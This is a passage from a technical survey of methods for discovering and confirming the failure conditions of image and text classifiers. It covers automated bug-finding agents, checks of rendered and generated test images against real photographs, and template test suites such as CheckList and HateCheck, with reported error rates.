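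For five kinds of bear in ImageNet, HiBug2 reported 1,086 error-prone combinations for the classifier ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model that connects images and text. One combination suggests that ResNet18 confuses white teddy bears with polar bears. The totals are a poor guide to the number of distinct faults, because one misclassified photograph can belong to many combinations and some combinations are included by chance. A combination counts as error-prone if its accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below the overall figure. ResNet18 scored 78% on separate test data, and at that accuracy about one in 20 groups of ten photographs would qualify by chance.

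The list nevertheless reflects real weaknesses. Adding 500 training photographs that matched the worst combinations raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random photographs raised it to 81.7%. The researchers also asked a language model to predict difficult combinations beyond those found in the data, and ResNet18's accuracy on them was 18.4% below its average. The worst tenth of the combinations overlapped by only 31% among the three classifiers, which is another reason to repeat the tests for each new classifier.

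Fewer and more specific hypotheses seem to work better. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study programs that locate objects in a picture, and use language models to propose descriptions such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors followed no consistent trend. On a benchmark of failures defined by experts, 74% of the method's 102 hypotheses matched a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 combinations.

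Random variation can pass that check, because the program takes the steepest trend it can find in any stretch of the data, and a stretch may contain as few as five objects. A version based on rank correlation, with a significance test and a correction for the number of hypotheses, performed about as well and is safer.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues against using any explanation from an outside model, because a caption may mention something that played no part in the classifier's decision. It uses classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive the class from those concepts. Switching a concept on or off shows how much it affects the predicted class. The method then groups errors that involve the same concept mistakes.

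This gives a more direct link to the decision, but it works only for classifiers with this design, and the concepts have to exist before the search begins. The objection is also weaker when a caption has passed a test. If adding a net to otherwise similar pictures raises the error rate, then the net contributes to the errors regardless of which model suggested it.

### Agents that form and test hypotheses

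In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) use a language model to run the whole investigation. Their agent, SAIA, can run the classifier, retrieve the images with the highest scores, generate new images and edit existing ones. It proposes an attribute that the classifier may rely on and designs experiments to test whether it does. When the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate check generates images with and without the attribute and compares the classifier's scores. If the scores do not differ enough, the agent revises its hypothesis and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

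In one example, the agent first concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. The check showed that the classifier gave its highest scores to pictures of a child playing with the bear, so the agent changed its hypothesis.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 recognition programs with planted weaknesses. Each program lowered an ordinary object detector's score whenever a chosen attribute was missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the programs' behaviour better than descriptions from similar agents without the final check. Five further programs required two attributes, such as a bench that had to be both wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. In another five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after the first success. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model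 from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

The agent did worse when the planted attribute contradicted common associations, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since the language model's expectations influence the search. This matters because people often did not expect the unlisted failures either.

SAIA also reported that YOLOv8, an object-detection program, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is a useful warning for anyone building a driver-assistance system, but it concerns scores, and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk may get a lower score and still be detected. The next step is to measure how often the program misses pedestrians in scenes with and without a crosswalk.

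### Putting a discovered factor to a controlled test

A factor found by any search method is still a hypothesis. The tester should define the factor's levels and run a controlled test on new images, because the images used to find the factor cannot also be used to confirm it.

A tester could take 200 photographs of crayfish without a net and edit a net into each. The tester also needs a third version of each photograph, in which plain weed covers the same parts of the animal. If accuracy falls equally with the net and the weed, the cause is that part of the crayfish is hidden. If it falls only with the net, the mesh is misleading the classifier. The tester can then add the net to the list of factors and combine it with lighting, blur and viewpoint.

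When a latent direction has no name, any description of it may be wrong, so the tester needs to check it. Several people who do not know the results should first describe what changes in the pictures. The tester then reproduces that change by other means. For example, if a style dimension seems to add noise, the tester can use a filter to add similar noise to real digits. If accuracy stays high, the description missed whatever misled the classifier, and the tester still does not know what condition to look for when the classifier is in use.

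## Checking that the failures occur on real data

A classifier may do much better or worse on photographs of a condition than it does in a controlled test on generated or edited images of the same condition. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) reports a test of VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, on pictures of cats and dogs. The correct label was among its top three predictions for about 83% of the real pictures but only about 15% of the synthetic ones. It labelled many of the synthetic cats as chests, umbrellas or curtains.

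The gap can also be small. According to *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on the real photographs of CIFAR-10 correctly classified up to 96.86% of generated pictures of the same ten classes. The generated pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves little room for visible flaws. Testers therefore have to measure the gap for their own generator and task.

### Failures that come from the generator

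*Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) compares a skin-lesion classifier's results on real and generated melanomas. The classifier recognised 1,048 of 1,061 real melanomas (98.8%) but only 833 of 1,000 generated ones (83.3%). The second result may overstate how often the classifier misses melanomas, because the generator may have produced some without their telltale signs. A dermatologist would need to examine the generated images to find out how many.

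*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) divides faulty edits that add bad weather to photographs into those that look artificial and those that change the content of the scene. Of the faulty fog edits, 88% only looked artificial and 10% changed the content, while 28% of the faulty snow edits changed the content. A tester who adds snow should therefore check that the object is still there as well as whether the snow looks real.

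A generator can also link things that the prompt keeps apart. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, studied classifiers built from the same denoising network as a text-to-image model. When they gave the network a picture of a table and a round clock with a prompt for a square table, it drew squared shapes on the clock. These classifiers also relied heavily on the background, and they suspect similar faults in image generation. If a snowy forest makes the generator draw a minivan that looks a little like a snowplow, the generator has partly caused the tested classifier's wrong answer.

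Some failures are genuine but irrelevant. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that models that reason about several pictures generally do worse on generated scenes than on real ones. Possible reasons include unusual backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. A failure on such a scene matters only if similar scenes will occur in use. Testers can check this against the operational design domain, without taking any photographs.

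### Failures that the generator cannot produce

Generated tests can also miss real failures. Metzen and colleagues note that some groups of images share a geometric layout that is hard to express in a prompt. If a text-to-image model cannot generate images of a certain group of people, the tester will not discover that the classifier does badly on them.

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, measured a gap of this kind in drone images. They compared generated and real images of five kinds of scene, defining "small" so that a quarter of the real objects in each kind of scene were small. Among the generated objects, only 1.05% were small in scenes of illegal parking, 0.78% in illegal fishing and 0.35% in water rescue. A detector that misses distant swimmers could therefore score almost as well on the generated water-rescue images as one that finds them.

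### Rebuilding simulated failures in a real room

The most direct check on simulated failures comes from *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), which describes a program of the same name. The tester gives 3DB a set of 3D objects and surroundings, then chooses a search strategy and which factors to vary, such as the object's position, the zoom or the background. 3DB renders the scenes with Blender, a free 3D program, runs the classifier on them and displays its accuracy by factor.

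The researchers tested ResNet-18, which scores 69.8% on ImageNet, with objects from 16 classes against 20 backgrounds. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. They also rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The classifier did best when the mug was set against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are more common. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter probably matters more than whether a mug is usually found in that setting.

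Combining factors revealed further failures. The classifier usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not in one well-lit mountain scene. When the researchers gave household objects the skins of zebras, crocodiles and other animals, accuracy fell by 90 to 95% on images the classifier had previously got right. It classified by texture more often than by shape.

A map of accuracy by visible surface showed that the mug was harder to recognise when its inside was in view. The researchers suspected that the classifier associated mugs with coffee, so they filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's answer stayed the same across all mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee.

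To find out whether such failures occur outside the simulation, the researchers furnished a studio and built a matching 3D model of it. They used real objects for which they had 3D scans. For each object, they selected ten rendered scenes, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They recreated each scene in the studio and photographed it with a phone, using an app that laid the rendering over the camera view to help them line up the object.

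The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Half of the selected scenes were simulated failures, so the expected agreement would be 50% if results on the renderings were unrelated to results on the photographs. Because of this equal split, 85% is also the average of the share of simulated failures that recurred on the photographs and the share of simulated successes that did, so each share must be at least 70%.

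This is strong evidence that a careful rendering can predict failures in the scene it depicts. But the researchers had modelled this one room in detail and adjusted the objects' surfaces by hand. They did not rebuild the 408 downloaded surroundings or make a hammer with zebra skin. They also compared single scenes, so the experiment does not show that a condition with 30% accuracy in simulation would have the same accuracy in the studio.

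Agreement was better for objects made of simple materials, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for metal objects such as the hammer and drill. These differences are tentative because there were only ten photographs per object. For an object with eight matches out of ten, the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97%.

Before adding any difficulty, the researchers had also rendered each object in a simple pose on a white background. These are some of the results:

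| Object | Plain rendering | ImageNet photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Coffee mug | 13.4% | 42% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% |
| Lemon | 100% | 76% |
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |

A tester who skipped this step and measured 15% for the bowl in a cluttered kitchen would blame the clutter, although the bowl does hardly better on a plain white background. The experiments with 408 surroundings and with different liquids call for the same caution, because they used the mug, which the classifier seldom recognised even under the easiest conditions.

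The bowl and the mug were among the objects for which photographs and renderings agreed best, so the renderer may not be at fault, and ResNet-18 may really have trouble with that particular bowl. But one scanned bowl cannot represent all bowls, so a tester needs several 3D models for each class.

### Sixteen photographs of orange minivans

Metzen and colleagues looked for real examples of their best-known failure, in which classifiers mistake a small orange minivan in a snowy forest for a snowplow. They used CLIP to search LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, for the pictures that best matched their prompt, then sorted the results by hand and kept 16.

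| Classifier | Called a snowplow, generated images | Called a snowplow, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

Classifiers also label photographs of real minivans as snowplows, so the error does not come purely from the generator.

The photographs do not support the estimated rates. If ConvNeXt-B's true error rate on these photographs were 1%, the chance of six or more errors in 16 would be about one in 100 million. The photographs must therefore differ from the generated images in some way that affects this classifier. The observed rate of 6 out of 16, or 38%, is not a reliable estimate of its error rate on real orange minivans either, because even for a random sample the 95% confidence interval would run from 15% to 65%.

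The sample was not random, because CLIP ranked the pictures by how well they matched a text, which favours scenes with a lot of snow and a very orange vehicle. Some of those vehicles may have been road-service vans, which look more like snowplows than family cars do. Web collections also contain many near-copies, and several photographs of one vehicle would count as separate errors. Researchers who sort pictures by hand while knowing what they hope to find can favour striking examples without meaning to.

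The check also lacked a comparison group. Sixteen photographs of silver minivans in snowy forests, found in the same way, would have shown whether the colour matters. Wiles and colleagues did include one when they searched for photographs of flies with and without flowers.

A classifier that does well on generated data can still fail on real photographs. ConvNeXt-B had an error rate of 1% on the generated data, so a tester would have concluded that it didn't have this weakness, but it did almost as badly as VGG16 on the photographs.

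### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

Researchers have debated since 2020 whether classifiers that cope with artificial noise and blur also cope with changes in real photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They argue that a fair comparison must account for each model's accuracy on the standard test set. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new set, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

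They therefore fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the standard set, using ordinary models. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard set and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one. The correlation between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, was only 0.24. For adversarial examples it was −0.05.

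Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, responded by testing classifiers on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every type of method that improved results on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C, such as larger networks or more varied training images, also helped with real blur. But training on artificially altered images hardly helped with a change of country. A network trained to classify shopfronts in North America had an error rate of 27% there and 57% in France, and the best of four methods only reduced the French error rate to 55%.

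The two studies are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. ImageNetV2 does not contain unusual amounts of blur or noise, so it tests whether resistance to corruptions is a sign of general robustness, and apparently it is not. Someone looking for failure conditions needs to know whether a classifier's performance on artificial blur predicts its performance on real blur. The blurry photographs test this, and the results were favourable.

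Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found that the choice of corruptions affects how closely robustness to them tracks robustness on natural images. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and colour distortions. Robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they came from the same category and 0.10 if they didn't. Robustness to sets of six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.67 with robustness on five collections of natural images. This rose to 0.72 for sets with one corruption from each category. Both correlations with natural images are much higher than 0.24, probably because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy and a different selection of models.

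For weather, the answer depends on the effect. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the networks' scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
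|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The brightness filter makes pictures lighter, so it was unlikely to imitate night. The fog result is more troubling, because artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the averages that researchers do not need to collect real images to compare networks, but that goes too far for anyone concerned with fog or darkness in particular.

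### When generated tests pick a different winner

Zhi and colleagues asked whether a buyer would choose the same model using generated drone images as using real ones. In their first case, they tested how well four models detected debris on roads in 76 real and 200 generated images. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of debris found with the share of detections that are correct.

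| Model | F1, real images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

Every score fell, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The researchers then resampled the images 10,000 times to see which differences could be due to chance. Gemini's lead over each of the other models held on both sets, but the order of those three remained uncertain. Rex-Omni found about as much debris as before, but its false alarms rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image.

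In the second case, four detectors of vehicles and pedestrians all scored higher on generated images than on real ones, and the best detector on real images came last on the generated ones. However, the scores on real images were close, between 18.3 and 20.5 out of 100, and the researchers did not calculate how much of that difference could be due to chance. The generated images also showed different kinds of scene from the real ones. The reversal shows that two test sets with the same class labels are not necessarily comparable, but it does not isolate the effect of using generated images.

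All these studies compare models or training methods under a given change. A tester with one classifier instead wants to know whether the conditions rank in the same order on real images as on generated ones, and has to check this directly.

### A procedure for confirming a failure

1. **Inspect the images** of both the failing condition and a neutral baseline. Apart from the requested change, the object should look as it does in the original data, a criterion from *Dataset Interfaces* (2023).
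2. **Run a second classifier on the same images** to help rule out pictures of the wrong object. A good result does not prove that the first classifier fails on photographs, and as ConvNeXt-B showed, it does not clear the second one either.
3. **Collect a small matched sample of real images.** It should contain photographs of the failing condition and of a comparison condition, ideally with the same objects in the same places. The tester should choose them before running the classifier, and people who do not know its answers should confirm the labels.
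4. **Compare the ranking of the conditions, and only then the rates.** A generator can lower accuracy under every condition and still put the conditions in the right order.

The number of photographs needed depends on how much accuracy drops. If it falls from 95% to 60%, about 25 photographs of each condition give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A fall from 95% to 85% needs about 150 of each for the same chance.

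Suppose a tester has 200 generated images and 40 photographs for each of five conditions, and measures a road-sign classifier on all of them:

| Condition | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 97.5% |
| Rain by day | 84% | 95% |
| Dry night | 80% | 90% |
| Fog by day | 62% | 92.5% |
| Rainy night | 45% | 65% |

The tester can compare each pair of conditions using the rule that Zhi and colleagues apply to pairs of models. If both kinds of image show a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, the order of the pair is confirmed when the differences are in the same direction and reversed when they are in opposite directions. Otherwise, the order remains open. Here the rainy night is confirmed as worse than each of the other four conditions, and the remaining six pairs stay open.

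Fog lowers the classifier's performance by 28 percentage points on the generated images but only 5 on the photographs. With 40 photographs of each condition, the true drop on photographs is unlikely to exceed about 15 points. Either the artificial fog is too thick or the photographs show only light fog. The tester should compare how far away objects remain visible in both sets before dismissing the failure.

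The tester should report the 65% accuracy measured on real photographs of the rainy night, with a confidence interval of roughly 50% to 80%, rather than the 45% measured on generated images. Even the upper end of that interval is below a required accuracy of 90%. If nobody can photograph a condition safely or in time, the report should list the failure as unconfirmed.

The procedure so far can only rule out false failures. To look for real failures that the generator doesn't produce, the tester can start from the errors on the ordinary real test set and try to reproduce each kind with the generator. For example, if the classifier misses small, distant signs in photographs but the generator always draws signs large and near, the tester has to use real images to test the effect of size and distance.

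## Applying the method to text classifiers

One word can change a sentence's correct label. Adding "not" to "The food was good" reverses the opinion, whereas blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its label. Spelling errors, or the name of the city in a complaint about an airline, are usually nuisance factors. Negation and quotation often change the label, so the tester has to work out the correct label for each level of these factors.

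A single level can also hide differences between the inputs it covers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy on an inference task differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". Testing only with "not" therefore covers one level of negation and leaves prefixes untested.

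### Templates and the CheckList matrix

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and a program for testing language software. The tester fills in a table whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, coping with typing errors, and working out who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** consists of simple sentences with known labels.
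- An **invariance test** changes something that should not matter and expects the same answer.
- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way. For example, an added insult should not make a tweet's sentiment more positive.

Most minimum functionality tests come from templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". The program inserts every combination of words from three lists, so lists of ten words each give 1,000 sentences, all of them negative. The language model RoBERTa helps fill the lists by suggesting words for a gap, as in "I really ___ the flight", and the tester sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral. Sentences take almost no effort to produce, so a tester can often try all combinations, whereas an image tester would have to select some of them.

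Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a program that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 serious bugs on average. Those with a list of capabilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had the template tools found 6.2, so most of the gain came from knowing which factors to consider. But the templates raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198, and five are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

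### Tests that need no new labels

Invariance and directional tests compare two answers from the same classifier, so they work on text that nobody has labelled. Suppose a classifier gives a tweet a positivity score $s(x)$, and $x'$ is the same tweet with "You are lame." at the end. The directional test fails if

$$s(x') > s(x) + 0.1$$

In the invariance tests, the classifier fails if its answer changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1. For example, a score that rises from 0.40 to 0.55 is a failure, whatever the tweet's true sentiment.

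If changing the name of a city changes the classifier's answer but not the correct label, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A failure rate of 20% therefore means that at least 10% of all the answers, before and after the change, are wrong. The test can't show which answers are wrong, and it can't detect when the classifier makes the same mistake twice. A classifier that always answers "neutral" with the same score passes every test of both types, so the tester still needs some labelled sentences.

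Language models used as classifiers can also give different answers to an identical prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates this variation between runs from variation caused by irrelevant changes in wording. A tester should do the same by running the unchanged sentence several times. If 3% of answers change without any edit and 5% change after the city name is changed, the new name accounts for only about two of those five percentage points.

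### What CheckList found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment classifiers, along with BERT and RoBERTa models that they had trained on movie reviews. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
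| "The food is not poor" (minimum functionality) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (minimum functionality) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

These products and models are long out of date, but the BERT result shows why the tests were useful. BERT was right on 91.5% of the movie reviews that contained a negation, so a tester who checked only those reviews would have seen no problem. Many of them probably contained other clues to the reviewer's opinion. The template sentences did not have those clues, and BERT failed on most of them.

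Microsoft's team spent about five hours with the method. Although they already had their own tests for negation and other capabilities, they found many bugs they had not known about.

### One template with two factors

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a BERT model that answers questions about a short text. One template was "{person 1} is not a {profession}, {person 2} is", followed by the question "Who is a {profession}?" The model has to choose between two names, so the task is much like binary classification. The factors are the profession and the gender of the correct person. The other person always has the opposite gender.

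The four failure rates come from the paper. The averages assume equally many sentences in each cell.

| | Correct answer is a woman | Correct answer is a man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% | 46.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| Average | 46.6% | 31.9% | 39.2% |

The model nearly always succeeds in two of the four conditions and usually fails in the other two, but the averages show a moderate failure rate at every level of both factors. Changing the correct answer from a man to a woman raises the failure rate by 85.9 percentage points for doctors and lowers it by 56.5 points for secretaries. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 142.4 points, while the main effects are only about 14 points each.

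One new factor, whether the correct answer fits the stereotype of a male doctor and a female secretary, describes the pattern better. The average failure rate is 3.6% when the answer fits the stereotype and 74.8% when it does not. The low rate does not prove that the model understands "not", because a model that ignored the sentence and chose by stereotype would also get those cases right. The correct person is also always named second, so adding "Mary is a doctor, John is not" would make word order a third factor and show whether it matters.

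### HateCheck: from interviews to 29 tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test suite of this kind. It tests classifiers that detect hate speech, which it defines as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. The team used earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate to list 59 functions, which are specific kinds of text that a classifier should get right. The list includes quotation because several interviewees had seen moderation systems flag posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

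The researchers kept 29 functions that they could test with single English sentences and clear labels. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Eighteen functions cover forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

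Most sentences came from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators judged each of the 3,901 sentences. At least four agreed with the intended label in all but 22 cases. The researchers removed those 22 sentences and all others from the same templates, so that each group kept the same number. This left 3,728 sentences.

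They then tested four classifiers, including two commercial ones, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. Perspective had the best overall accuracy, 76.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "hateful" every time would have scored 68.8%. The results by function are more informative:

| Function | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | hateful | 100.0% | 1.4% |
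| Harmless profanity | not hateful | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated positive statement ("[group] lives do not matter") | hateful | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Negated hateful statement ("No [group] deserves to die") | not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quotation that condemns hate | not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Each result has to be read alongside the result on the contrasting test. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate, but it labelled almost everything harmless. Perspective distinguished hateful from harmless profanity, but it labelled nearly all sentences containing a negation as hateful, whatever they meant.

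These figures are less precise than the number of sentences suggests. The 133 examples of negated hate come from 19 sentence patterns, each repeated for seven groups. If a classifier fails on a pattern for one group, it will probably fail for the others, so a tester should calculate margins of error from the 19 patterns.

Repeating the same sentences for each group is useful for comparing a classifier's accuracy across groups. One of the other classifiers, a BERT model, correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other groups.

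### Language models on the same tests in 2025 and 2026

Some open language models initially did no better on the hardest functions. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 wrongly labelled 94% of the condemning quotations as hateful, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Mistral's error rate was 77%.

Newer models do much better on HateCheck. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. Perspective's balanced accuracy in 2020 works out to 68.9%. One of the four models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it.

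The gap for women also persists in some models. For each group $g$, Wang and Song compare the errors on a template with the average for the other six groups on the same template:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong on template $t$ with group $g$ and 0 if it is right. On 325 hateful templates, $\Delta$ for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 sentences about women, or 9.8%, so its average miss rate for the other groups was about 1.5%. It labelled "I really can't stand women like you" harmless but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful.

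Hy4's explanation for such misses was usually that the text expressed personal dislike of an individual. This may not be what produced the label, because the prompt asked for the label before the explanation. The different answers are stronger evidence, since only the name of the group had changed. They are also a problem under any definition of hate speech that protects both groups, because any argument about whether "women like you" insults a group or a person applies equally to "trans people like you".

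Comparing error rates between groups can be misleading when the test sentences differ. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and HateCheck includes these for only some groups. The gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points when the groups were compared on identical templates.

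The prompt can also affect where a language model fails. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, the gap for women shrank only slightly, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, and chance could explain the change. For immigrants, Hy4's gap grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national origin but not immigrants, and Hy4's output cited this omission as the reason for answering "not hateful". A tester should therefore rerun the test suite whenever the prompt changes.

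*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends HateCheck to ten other languages. It leaves out slur homonyms and reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores between 80 and 89 out of 100 in these four languages. Before any extra training, the models were generally weakest on sentences that quote or mention hate in order to condemn it, and they also had trouble with negated hate.

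### Being right on every variant

A stricter score counts an item as correct only if the model gets all its close variants right. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. The test covers question answering, partly about pictures, so its figures do not carry over to classifiers. In addition, at least one model had already got each starting question wrong.

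*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a similar drop for 21 models on reworded questions. Median accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, was 93.8%, but the median share of problems that a model solved in every wording was 77.8%. The median model solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it failed in their original wording. Failure on a single sentence is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot handle a condition.

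Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If a model is right on 97% of questions and its errors are independent, it gets all four variants right only $0.97^4$, or 88.5%, of the time. Wang and Song checked this on pairs of texts. DeepSeek was right on 95.5% of one set of movie reviews and 92.0% of their edited versions. With independent errors, it would get both right 87.9% of the time, and the measured figure was 87.7%. The stricter score therefore added almost no information beyond the two accuracies.

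Checking whether errors occur together helps identify the conditions under which a classifier fails. In HateCheck pairs of a plain sentence and its misspelt version, Hy4's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.55. Hy4 tended to miss the same statements about women in both spellings, which suggests that the failure condition involves the group rather than the spelling.

### Unnatural sentences, disputed labels and leaked tests

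HateCheck's sentences average nine words and have no conversation around them, so a failure rate on them is not a failure rate on a real platform. Language models can write more varied sentences, but not necessarily better tests. Ng and colleagues asked native speakers to judge a sample of each kind, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Language | Naturalness, templates | Naturalness, generated | Generated sentence tests the intended function |
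|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Tagalog | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Thai | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Vietnamese | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

People had edited the templates, and the generator was a small regional model, so a stronger generator might do better. The last column shows the most serious problem, because a sentence that should contain a negation but lacks one cannot test how the classifier handles negation.

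The choice of generator also affects the result. According to *HateBench* (2025), Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of harmless texts by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those by GPT-4. Profanity appeared in 17% of these GPT-3.5 texts and 53% of the GPT-4 texts. Yet Perspective had classified HateCheck's harmless profanity almost perfectly, so it may have trouble when profanity appears with other features, such as the name of a group. HateCheck does not test this because it deliberately tests one function at a time. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding compound sentences in future work.

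Some labels depend on a definition or on context. All four models in Wang and Song's study got the same 26 HateCheck sentences wrong, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce. In 24 of them, the target was an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts this as abuse but not hate speech. The models' answer would be right for a platform that bans all abuse, so the tester has to adapt the labels to the platform's rules before counting failures. Invariance tests carry a similar risk, because an edit can change the correct label. Changing "Paris" to "Chernobyl" in "The hotel reminded me of Paris" also changes the sentiment.

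HateCheck's sentences and labels are public on GitHub, so newer language models may have seen them in training, and high scores could partly reflect memory. Leaked answers are less likely to explain the failures, since HateCheck labels the missed sentences about women correctly and memorizing those labels would have helped a model classify them. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. A tester with templates can do something similar by keeping some patterns private and writing new ones for each round. Putting new words into an old pattern is not enough, because a model may have learned which label goes with the pattern.

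## Reporting the conditions and deciding when to stop testing

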